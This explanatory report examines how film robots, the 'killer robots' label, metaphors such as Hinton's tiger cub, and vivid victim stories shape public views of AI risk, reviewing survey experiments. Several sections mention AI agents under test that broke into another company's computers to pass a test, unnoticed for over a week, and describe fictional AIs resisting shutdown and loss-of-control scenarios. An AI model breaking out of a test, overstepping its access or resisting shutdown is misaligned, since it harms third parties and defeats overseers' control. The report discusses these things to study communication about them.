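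Carpenter, the political scientist who surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013, also studied the people campaigning against them. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events. The paper cites "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", a 2014 article from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' own website, so the campaign was willing to make use of a Hollywood film. Carpenter had earlier written on the blog Duck of Minerva that, judging from her conversations with campaigners, the label "killer robots" was always more about engaging the media, and that it seemed to have worked. This motive is believable, since a campaign needs media coverage to persuade the public, but it is also the one campaigners would prefer to admit to when critics accuse them of scaremongering.

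### What it gets wrong

Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternatives to the usual stock pictures, wants editors to give up film robots altogether. AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025) summarises the project's argument that pictures inspired by science fiction mislead people about what AI can do, take responsibility away from its makers, and leave the public frightened or confused and less able to act. Chubb and Çetin, who advise the project, add in *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022) that such pictures hide the part people play. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Can AI visuals move away from blue brains and cyborgs* compares illustrating a story about generative AI with a robot to illustrating a story about apples with a pear.

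These critics mostly have everyday AI in mind, which film robots make look more dangerous than it is. Material about catastrophe is meant to convey danger, so the objection there has to be that film robots show the wrong kind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need bodies. People who expect a metal skeleton may be reassured that robots still struggle with stairs. A polite chatbot, or a company's promise never to build an evil machine, may reassure those who expect hatred, although neither the paperclip maximiser nor the AI in the story of Sable hates anyone.

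Picturing a robot is less misleading for autonomous weapons, because an armed drone really is a robot that kills. But the Terminator is part of a machine rebellion, while a drone that strikes whatever matches its target profile is doing what its users set it to do. Comparing the two makes the danger easy to dismiss. The American defence official in Russell's story about Skynet was probably right, but was responding to the film's scenario rather than to Russell's worry about the sheer number of weapons.

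HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, calls the figure of the runaway machine rhetorically powerful but "analytically misleading", first because AI is not a single actor detached from human decisions, and second because the central problem is many creeping dangers rather than one existential threat. The first is an objection to the imagery, and people who fear extinction can accept it. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee of people decides whether to continue. The second is a view about which risks matter most, and using different imagery won't resolve that disagreement.

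The films' plots often explain AI risk better than their images do. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off. It responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill them. Without the time travel, this plot illustrates instrumental convergence fairly well, because a system can't pursue any goal once it is switched off. A still from the film, however, shows only a skeleton with a gun. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), would be a closer match for loss of control. It appears as a calm voice and a red lens, and it has a mission. It starts killing the crew when it learns that they may disconnect it. Younger audiences are probably less likely to recognise HAL, though.

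The critics also overstate some things. Chubb and Çetin describe stock image libraries, and newspapers don't necessarily choose the pictures that are most common there. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 pictures that six German newspapers and magazines printed with articles about AI in 2019 and in 2022–23, and found that people appeared more prominently than robots. In Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher complains that a lone brain or a robot in a thinking pose makes AI look cleverer than it is. That was fair when most AI did one narrow task, but it is much less fair now that AI agents can divide the work of a break-in among themselves. The complaint that these pictures hide the people in charge remains more convincing.

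### The "killer robots" label

When the campaign started in 2013, a columnist at *Forbes* accused it of using scare tactics. Carpenter replied that the accusation made sense only if the words "killer robots" made people more afraid, and she tested whether they did. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read a question about autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about either a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

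The wording made almost no difference to either answer. With 500 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the label could have shifted opinion by three or four points undetected. But it can't have caused the opposition, because most people who read the dry version were also opposed.

One reader of Carpenter's post had the opposite worry, that comic-book language makes a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter answered that she had been testing for both effects and had found little sign of either. But both could exist and cancel out in the average, for example if the label frightens one person in ten and makes another one in ten dismiss the issue.

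Kevin Young and Carpenter later looked for people who react differently from the average, in a study they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several featuring killer robots. A random half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of it.

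Young and Carpenter seem to have analysed the same survey as Carpenter, but more thoroughly, so their result for the label probably does not independently confirm Carpenter's. The result for science-fiction fans is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned people to watch films and fans differ from other people in many ways. In other American surveys, people who watch more science fiction have been more favourable to AI and gene editing, so the genre does not simply turn its audience against technology. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because the reminder was assigned at random, but the effect appeared only in a small group, where false positives are common.

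Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans fear the weapons themselves, not the campaign's language. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons and seldom mentioned science fiction. But people do not always know where their fears come from, and reminding them of films they already know only tests the effect of thinking about those films. By 2013 Americans had known the Terminator for almost thirty years. Answering Scharre's question of whether they would have feared these weapons without it would require a comparison group that had never heard of it.

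### Pictures of the Terminator

No published experiment seems to have placed different pictures above the same news story about AI and measured how readers responded. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, but it showed the pictures with a survey question. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, another read that it could "spell the end of humanity", a third read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

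The researchers also randomly varied the pictures. Some people saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, some saw two friendly household robots, and some saw no picture. The rest saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (hostile) to 4 (supportive).

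The pictures alone had no significant effect. The texts had a small effect: support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra sentence. But the effect of a picture depended on the text beside it. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the frightening one.

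That gap of half a point probably exaggerates the effect of a matching picture. The study had 16 groups of about 120 people, and the highest and lowest group averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points even if neither the texts nor the pictures had any effect. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern (p = 0.01), and the highest and lowest averages were in the groups where one would expect them if pictures reinforce a text that agrees with them. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that many people weren't familiar enough with AI to interpret the pictures alone, such as a Skynet logo.

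### Human-like language and frightening texts

A writer can also make software seem like a person without showing a robot, by writing that it "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes readers' views. They took explanatory articles about large language models (the software behind chatbots) and recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube), and edited each into two versions with the same content. One version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other states that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

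Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 US residents. Of these, 718 read one of the edited versions. The other 97 read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When the researchers analysed the two technologies together, the data favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the one about losing control of AI. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the result on loss of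 control was also inconclusive. The researchers note that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (a factor of about 37). The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of wordings because it measured the same people before and after reading, with no comparison group that read something else. The questions about safety testing also changed after the reading. If the later questions were more likely to prompt doubt, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The result on loss of control has the same problem, but the result on society does not, because that question stayed the same. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence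 that a frightening text can make someone's general view of AI more negative within an hour, but it doesn't establish whether such a text makes loss of control more believable.

### What dystopian stories changed

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested the effects of fiction, though not fiction about AI. In three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 students, some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel elite, and watched scenes from the film. Others read and watched nothing, and one group in the first experiment got a similar story, *Divergent*. Everyone then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how justified various actions against an unjust government are.

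In the first experiment, the average rating for violent protest was 20 after *The Hunger Games* and 12 without it, and the averages for armed rebellion were 22 and 13. *Divergent* had similar effects. The ratings are points on a slider, and the averages stayed near the "never justifiable" end. Writing for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the increases as about eight percentage points, which could wrongly suggest that eight more people in every hundred came to support violence.

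The second experiment ruled out the obvious explanation that any violent film would have the same effect. Clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are violent but not about politics, made no significant difference. In the third, some students read real news reports and watched real footage of the Thai protests of 2013–14, including bloody injuries, and this also had little effect. Jones and Paris conclude that fiction can be more powerful than news, which goes further than their data support. In the third experiment, *The Hunger Games* raised ratings for violent protest and armed rebellion by only five points compared with seeing nothing, which was not statistically significant. The news was also about a distant country, while many students already knew the heroine of the fiction.

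Across the three experiments, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were not significantly more likely to say they would sign petitions, contact their representative, volunteer or post about politics (the averages were 63 and 60 out of 100). The story made violence seem somewhat more justifiable without making ordinary political action more likely, which is close to the opposite of what most campaigners want. It did not reduce trust in politicians, although people often say dark fiction does. A film about AI might not have the same effects, because both the story and the study's questions were about unjust governments. The risk of making violence seem justifiable would be greatest for a film whose villains are a tyrannical company and the officials protecting it.

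### Why a story can do more than a label

These results seem to depend more on whether a text gives people a new reason to support or oppose something than on its length. Rosendorf and colleagues greatly increased support for the autonomous drone with only a few words about error rates, and Horowitz also changed opinion with short scenarios. Both gave people a new reason, but the label "killer robot" doesn't give one to someone who has just read that a machine will decide whom to kill.

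A story can also supply reasons, by showing who did what, how it ended, and often who deserved the outcome. Jones and Paris also argue that people raise fewer objections when they are following a fictional plot. A picture seems to fall somewhere in between. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, a picture had no effect on its own but seems to have strengthened a sentence that told people how to interpret it.

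Part of the contrast comes from how researchers designed the studies. They compared one label with another for the same thing, but they compared *The Hunger Games* with nothing, and the Doomsday readers with their own earlier answers. An effect is easier to find when the comparison is with nothing. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same story about loss of control, one with a humanoid robot and one with software in a data centre, but nobody seems to have done this.

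Critics of film robots worry most about whether people understand how the harm would happen, and none of the studies measured this. Two people can be equally opposed to autonomous weapons even if one of them expects the weapons to be metal skeletons. The experiments largely clear campaigners of frightening the public with a label, but they don't rule out that film robots mislead people about how the harm would happen.

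The best argument for film robots is that a Terminator might stop people from scrolling past, which is roughly what Carpenter's campaigners hoped a striking label would do with journalists. The studies don't test this either, because every participant had agreed to read the material. A campaign might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy if film robots do attract attention, but otherwise it has little reason to use them, because they seem to be only slightly persuasive.

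### One news item with three pictures

Suppose an editor is choosing a picture for this item about the Hugging Face incident: "AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July. OpenAI took more than a week to notice." The table shows what a reader might reasonably take from each of three pictures. These are inferences, not findings.

| Picture | Implied cause | Implied remedy |
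|---|---|---|
| A still from *The Terminator* | A machine has turned against people | Destroy it, or stop building armed robots |
| A glowing blue brain | The software has started to think for itself | Find out whether it is conscious, or hope that it is kind |
| Engineers beside the servers that run the models | A company lost track of its own test | Isolate and monitor tests properly, and hold the company responsible |

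Comparing the models to the Terminator suggests that they were fighting an enemy, when they were trying to pass a test. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI and gives readers nothing they could raise with a member of parliament.

The brain looks more neutral but may be the most misleading of the three, because it could make the story look like good news. According to AIhub, Myra Cheng and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected more than 12,000 answers in 2023 and 2024. Comparisons such as "God" and "brain" were among the best predictors of trust in AI and willingness to use it. This is a correlation, and it concerns words rather than images, but it suggests that many people find a brain impressive and not alarming.

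The photograph comes closest to the advice in Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023), which recommends pictures that are specific to the technology and show people working with it. But an engineer looking calmly at a screen suggests that somebody is keeping watch, when in this story nobody noticed the break-in for more than a week. The caption has to correct that impression, for example: "OpenAI staff ran the test on servers like these. They did not notice the break-in for more than a week." If the engineers in the photograph don't work for OpenAI, the caption should say so, or the editor should use a picture of servers alone.

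The guide also recommends that pictures show what the technology can do "and nothing more". An editor can follow that rule for an incident that has happened, but not for an article about extinction, which would require abilities that no system has yet shown. The editor can come closest by clearly labelling the picture as an imagined scene and making the imagined part match the article. For an article about software that takes over a power grid, the picture could show a control room whose operators are locked out.

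### Mentioning the film and then correcting it

Leaving the Terminator out of an article doesn't remove it from readers' minds. Many will think of it anyway, and some will decide that the writer has watched too many films. The alternative is to bring it up first, as Engagious did when it added to its second script that the risks sound like science fiction. For loss of control, a speaker could put it like this:

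"This may remind you of *The Terminator*. The film is right that a machine might try to stop people from switching it off. But it wouldn't have to hate us or have a metal body. It would be software running in a data centre, and it might resist because being switched off would stop it from finishing whatever it was doing. It could break into other computers, or pay people to do things for it. AI models have already broken into another company's computers, though only to pass a test."

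The passage begins with what the film gets right, so the listener doesn't feel foolish for having thought of it. It then replaces the robot's body and hatred with something else. A speaker who said only "this is not *The Terminator*" would leave the audience picturing only the Terminator. Without the words "though only", the last sentence would suggest that the models had been resisting shutdown.

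No experiment seems to have compared this approach with leaving the film out, and it could backfire by making listeners think of killer robots when they hadn't been. Many people see only an article's headline and picture, so an article titled "Why AI is not the Terminator" with a picture of a Terminator may reinforce the idea it is meant to correct. The comparison is safer in the body of a text, or in conversation with someone who has already mentioned Skynet.

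A campaigner against autonomous weapons needs to correct the film image in a different way. Some real weapons, like the robot in the film, have bodies and kill people, so denying the resemblance would be a mistake. The campaigner can say that the real machine has no will of its own and will attack whatever fits the profile its users gave it. An official's promise that the machine will never rebel does not answer that objection.

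## Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, diseases and animals

Communicators can compare AI with something people already fear or understand, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or a tiger, rather than with a machine from a film. These comparisons are short enough for a headline or an open letter, but listeners often infer more from them than the speaker meant.

### How features carry over

*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) explains the process using the way people talk about arguments as if they were wars. People "attack" a position, "defend" a point, and win or lose. These carried-over ideas, which linguists call entailments, help people understand the unfamiliar thing by treating it like the familiar one. They also make some of its features easy to overlook, such as the fact that two people may argue in order to find something out.

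What a metaphor implies can influence people even if nobody intended it. A journalist who writes about the AI "race" may mean only that several companies are working fast. But a race also has a winner and doesn't reward caution, and Stone warns that the word puts speed ahead of safety. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. That follows if AI is a race, but not if the winner can't control the AI it has built.

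The language of safety also carries assumptions. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, describes the academic Jack Stilgoe's response to a headline in which Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails would help, or whether it would be better to take a different path. People put guardrails on roads they intend to keep using, so anyone who asks for guardrails has already partly accepted that development should continue.

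### A procedure in five steps

A communicator can catch many unintended entailments by working through these steps before using a comparison:

1. Name the single point it should convey, in one plain sentence.
2. List what matches, keeping to features that bear on that point.
3. List what doesn't match, including differences that seem too obvious to mention.
4. Tell the audience the most important mismatch.
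5. Ask what people normally do about the familiar thing, and whether doing the same would help with AI.

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the review of 55 AI analogies for LawAI, suggests that policymakers ask similar questions: which features a metaphor highlights, which it obscures, what other metaphors could have been used, and which laws and institutions it makes seem relevant. Different metaphors suit different purposes, so Maas doesn't look for one correct metaphor. A public speaker also needs step 4, since the audience never sees the lists.

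### Nuclear war and pandemics

The best-known comparison is in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, a single sentence of 22 words. Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many others said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the short text was meant to overcome the difficulty people have in voicing concerns about the most severe risks.

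The statement says that governments should take the danger of AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, which they already work to prevent. AI resembles both in the number of people it could kill and in that no country can prevent the danger alone. The signatories did not say how likely extinction was. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers could take this to mean that the two risks are equally large, which the statement did not claim. Someone might think the risk from AI is smaller but give it the same priority because so few people are working on it.

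The main mismatch with nuclear war is that a bomb has no goals and does what its designers built it to do, whereas an AI system may do something its operators never wanted. A speaker could say, "Like nuclear war, this could kill people in every country, but an AI system might act without anyone deciding to use it." Another difference is that governments own the warheads, while private companies build the leading AI systems and sell them to people who find them useful. Inspectors can look for plants that enrich uranium, but anyone with a copy of a piece of software can make another. The specialised chips needed to train the largest models are easier to trace, so the comparison works better for hardware.

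People think of a treaty with inspections as the remedy for nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in the press release that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI. But some governments concluded from the bomb that they should have one too. Maas lists the comparison with nuclear weapons as an example of describing AI as a "critical strategic asset", which draws policymakers' attention to races between states as well as to the spread of the technology. Because nine countries have chosen to own nuclear weapons, advocates of cooperation should probably talk instead about nuclear war, which every government has reason to avoid.

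Hendrycks separately pointed out that few people were thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, which shows that a danger can be real before the public notices it. Like the AI in many loss-of-control stories, a virus spreads by copying itself and harms people without hating them. But it can't plan, or study a quarantine to get around it. The usual pandemic remedies are monitoring, stockpiles and a rapid response, which assume that society will recover afterwards. They would make sense for what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, but would come too late for the strict kind, which is permanent.

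### Hinton's tiger cub

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS News that the best way to understand the situation "emotionally" is that we are like "somebody who has this really cute tiger cub". He said you should worry unless you can be sure it won't turn on you when it grows up. He evidently still found the image useful in September 2026, when NDTV used it in the headline *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026).

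Good behaviour now doesn't guarantee good behaviour once the animal is stronger than its owner. The comparison conveys this in seconds and without mentioning robots. It also explains why people keep the cub, which is a pleasure to have around, as today's chatbots are for many of their users.

The main mismatch is that people know what tiger cubs become because they have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen an AI system far more capable than people. The comparison therefore assumes what sceptics dispute. It also sounds more certain than Hinton does. In the same interview, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and called this a "wild guess". Most people would probably think a full-grown tiger in the living room more dangerous than that. Finally, a more powerful AI model exists only because a company decided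 to build it, whereas a cub grows up by itself if somebody feeds it.

Comparing AI to a pet tiger suggests a different response from the one Hinton proposes. The owner should give the tiger to a zoo, which for AI would mean giving up the technology. In an October 2026 interview described in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton said that AI development will not stop, and that companies should have to prove a powerful system safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. He thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare.

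Medicines are therefore a better comparison for Hinton's policy, though a much less exciting one. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike a drug, can harm the public while it is still in the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped them. Maas similarly objects to treating AI as a product, because product safety rules can miss dangers that arise during development.

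### Gorillas and aliens

Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions. Stuart Russell, whose outline led to *Slaughterbots*, calls the prospect of people ending up in the gorillas' position the gorilla problem. The comparison is useful for audiences who expect AI to resemble the Terminator, because it shows that intelligence can matter more than strength and that the more intelligent species can do great harm without malice. People who clear a forest for farmland usually have nothing against the gorillas living in it.

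The obvious mismatch is that gorillas did not design human beings. They couldn't test early humans, change how they thought or decide against having them. Unless a speaker points this out, the comparison makes the outcome look inevitable, and the only remedies it suggests are never to build anything more intelligent than people or to hope that it will be kind. A speaker can make the mismatch part of the argument by saying, "We have a say about AI that gorillas never had about humans, and we should use it before AI is smarter than we are." Optimists can accept the comparison too, and point out that people have set up reserves to protect gorillas, which is some comfort, though most listeners would not want to live in one.

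Communicators have used aliens to make points about preparation and strangeness. On preparation, Russell imagines that an advanced civilisation emails to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message. On strangeness, Maas notes that people who describe AI as alien emphasise that it is inhuman, hard to understand and possibly deceptive. In October 2026, Hinton spoke of "alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*) and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. People would naturally want to contain an alien, so this comparison fits his proposal better than the tiger cub does.

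The comparison with aliens is misleading because aliens would arrive whether anyone wanted them or not, whereas AI companies build their systems on purpose, largely from human writing. The companies can also inspect and alter these systems, even if they understand only part of what they see. Hinton's verb, "creating", avoids the worst of this problem because it implies a creator who could be regulated, which "the aliens are coming" would not.

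| Comparison | What it explains | What it misleads about | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The scale of the harm and the need for countries to cooperate | Whether the danger can act by itself; how easily inspectors could trace it | Treaties and inspections, or an arms race |
| Pandemics | A danger can be real before the public notices it | Whether it can plan; whether society would recover | Monitoring and emergency response |
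| Tiger cub | Good behaviour now may not last | How much anyone knows about the adult; who makes it grow | Giving up the technology |
| Humans and gorillas | Intelligence can give control without strength or malice | How much say people have over what they build | Building nothing more intelligent than people |
| Aliens | AI may be very unlike a person; there is time to prepare | Where AI comes from and who is responsible for it | Containment or defence |

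### How much a comparison changes minds

No published experiment seems to have tested how any of these comparisons affects the public's view of AI. Research on other subjects suggests that the effect would be small. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews three meta-analyses of experiments comparing metaphors with literal language. Two of them found average correlations of 0.07 and 0.09 between using a metaphor and persuading people, equivalent to differences of about 0.14 and 0.18 standard deviations between groups of equal size.

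The third analysis, on politics, combined 91 experiments involving almost 35,000 participants. It found an average effect of 0.11 SD, which would be less than 3 points on the 100-point worry scale used earlier. Metaphors changed beliefs about the facts (0.29) more than attitudes (0.10), and had no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Metaphors of a few words had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.22 for those that shaped a whole message. A passing mention of a tiger cub will therefore probably achieve very little. A speech built around the cub might achieve more, but it would also give the audience longer to absorb the mismatches.

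Effects vary a good deal around these averages. Flusberg and colleagues report a much larger correlation, 0.42, for studies in which a single new metaphor appeared early in a message about a familiar subject. Loss of control over AI is unfamiliar, so metaphors for it may have a smaller effect. Flusberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which violent and dehumanising metaphors, such as a "plague" of immigrants, made readers more favourable to immigration. People who think a comparison is unfair may turn against the view it was meant to support.

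Metaphors can also steer people towards a remedy, as in the crime experiment described earlier. In another experiment, Flusberg and colleagues described deadlock in the US Congress to participants as either theatre or a battle. Participants then chose between ending round-the-clock media coverage of politicians, which fits the theatre metaphor, and forcing politicians to acknowledge their common obligations, which fits the battle metaphor. The remedy that matched the metaphor had an advantage of 7.8%, which grew to 13.4% when the remedies repeated the metaphor, for example by offering to "close the curtain" on the saga. This is a reason to take step 5 seriously, although participants had only two remedies to choose from.

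The evidence on comparisons for AI is indirect. Bingaman and colleagues called their frightening text a "Pandora's box" frame, but its whole message differed from that of the hopeful text, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of comparisons themselves. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the metaphors they collected from the public predict trust in AI. But somebody who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend, so the trust may come first.

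### The critics' case and the reply to it

Sinha thinks metaphors do much more harm than these averages suggest, because they distort people's understanding, misdirect public concern and derail the law. For example, "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, implies that the software normally perceives the truth and has temporarily failed to, but it produces true and false statements by the same process. Sinha also objects to reports about Hugging Face that described "rogue agency". *Metaphors for AI* adds that "hallucination" can shift blame from the developer to the model, and cites an argument from radiology research that calling software an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor.

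The one relevant experiment gives little support to the idea that such language changes whom the public blames. Hou and colleagues gave participants short stories in which AI did harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot sending a customer to a closed restaurant, and asked them to rank the user, the developer or operator, and the AI by responsibility. Reading descriptions of AI as human-like made no detectable difference to the rankings. The developer's ranking didn't clearly change among participants who read the Doomsday articles either, although one of those articles compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. The data fitted no change about three times better than a change, which is only moderate evidence. The nuclear comparison was also just one sentence in several pages.

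The critics have a better case about the law, because lawyers often decide how to treat a new thing by asking which old thing it resembles. Maas gives several examples. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the software a sophisticated collage tool, which suggests that it copies their work, while defenders likened it to an inspector who measures paintings without copying them. In American law, a chatbot might escape liability for what it writes if it counts as a kind of search engine, but might not if it counts as a creator of content. For autonomous weapons, lawyers have proposed comparisons with ordinary weapons, combatants, animals used in war and child soldiers. The choice matters because the law permits many weapons but forbids the recruitment of child soldiers. An average effect of 0.11 SD on survey respondents can't be used to predict how a comparison will affect a judge's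 ruling.

Sinha wants to dismantle the "mythological language" around AI. The usual reply is that every description of a new technology involves comparison, and Flusberg and colleagues likewise regard framing as an unavoidable part of communication. Sinha's own plain account of a language model calls it a text-prediction "engine", a word borrowed from machinery that makes the software sound more predictable than it is. Definitions without metaphors also influence which aspects of AI people notice. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by what it does technically, while policymakers more often define it by how closely it performs like a human, which may lead policymakers to focus on future threats.

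If every description leaves something out, no comparison can be neutral, but some are still worse than others. Leaving out the company that builds the system is a poor choice, and the company is easy to include. Hinton said that "we" have a tiger cub, which makes everyone the owner. A speaker could instead say "A few companies are raising tiger cubs, and they keep breeding bigger ones," which is just as easy to picture and makes clear whom to regulate.

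## Making an unfamiliar risk vivid and personal

Comparing AI to a tiger cub can show people what kind of danger AI might be, but not what it would do to anyone in particular. Trippenbach and colleagues find that extinction messages lack a personal point of reference. Communicators supply one by showing a single victim, telling an absorbing story or setting the danger in the audience's own lives.

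### How a victim, a story and closeness differ

A film about an AI system that shuts down a region's power grid could show Daniel, a six-year-old whose ventilator has stopped. This would draw on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to feel more for one specific person than for an anonymous group and to give more to help that person. A name, an age and a photograph are enough to produce the effect without a plot.

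The film could instead follow an engineer through the night as she tries to restore the power. This approach would rely on immersing viewers in the story. Psychologists call this immersion narrative transportation, a state in which attention, emotion and mental imagery all focus on the events of a story (Green and Appel, 2024, *Narrative Transportation*). Immersed viewers are less inclined to argue with the message. The story doesn't have to resemble their lives, since people easily become absorbed in situations very different from their own.

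The film could instead ask viewers what would stop working in their own homes within the hour. The question is meant to increase psychological closeness, which is how near a risk feels to one's own life in time, place, people affected and likelihood. A leaflet could ask the same question without a victim or a plot.

Vividness can help, but it doesn't always persuade. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, note that it had no effect in some experiments and backfired in others. They argue that the result depends on whether the information that comes to mind favours the message. Someone who clearly pictures a blackout may think of a neighbour on a ventilator, or of a disaster film that made them laugh.

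### One victim against statistics

Most research on the effect of presenting a single victim comes from charity appeals, and its results have become much less encouraging. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, reports that Maier and colleagues reran a classic study in 2024 and found no effect. In the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a sick child made people more emotional but not more willing to donate. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference in donations or policy support between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

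Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, still found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but people in a good mood did not. *Helping one or helping many?*, which combines 41 studies with 13,259 participants, links larger groups of victims to less help. That effect concerns the number of victims, not whether they are identified. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, propose that the two effects work through different mental processes.

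For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led a test of stories about AI that focus on a single victim. The team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions of similar length and tone, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

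Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those about an individual. The extra rise was 0.06, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.11. The team's summary doesn't give the length of the scale, but 0.06 would be small on any common worry scale. The result suggests that focusing on a single victim makes a message only a little more effective.

Ward and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect happens through an intermediate factor. About 0.04 of the 0.06 effect came through vividness, and almost none through a feeling that the risk was controllable. The summary concludes that vividness fully explains the effect, because the remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant. But that remainder is a third of the effect, and the study can't show that it is zero. The study also didn't assign vividness at random, so people who were already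 more worried may have found the stories more vivid.

The summary is inconsistent about which stories were more vivid. According to the text, it was the stories about individual victims, but according to a chart caption, it was the statistical ones. The mediation figures support the text. The team coded individual victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2, and the indirect effect of victim type on concern through vividness was −0.04. That number is the effect of victim type on vividness multiplied by the effect of vividness on concern, so one of the two must be negative. Either the statistical stories were less vivid and vividness went with more concern, or they were more vivid and vividness went with less concern. The second possibility would contradict the study's argument, so the caption is probably wrong. The caption also numbers the groups differently from the text, which suggests somebody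 swapped the labels. The raw data, which the team posted online, would settle the question.

The most compelling story was about an individual victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story set in a hypothetical future, and the others came from news reports. So a victim doesn't have to be real to be moving, which matters for catastrophes that haven't happened. But the comparison doesn't show that invented victims work as well as real ones, because a nerve agent is more frightening than a facial recognition error and no version of the story presented the attack as real.

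### Rewriting the strawberry

The team's summary illustrates its advice with two passages from debates about advanced AI. In the first, someone asks an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells but not its atoms. Few readers would see why this is dangerous. The better passage, according to the summary, describes AI systems that can do human-level work and so could earn money, rent more computers and quickly grow into a "population" of billions.

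The "population" passage is easier to picture than the strawberry one, but it makes a different point. One commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* objected that the strawberry was meant to explain a difficult technical problem, not to raise concern, and the study's team agreed. Nobody knows how to build a living strawberry cell by cell. An AI that could do so would need extraordinary tools, and the person who asked would have to trust it to use them only for that task. The "population" passage explains how AI systems could become numerous, but not why they would do harm.

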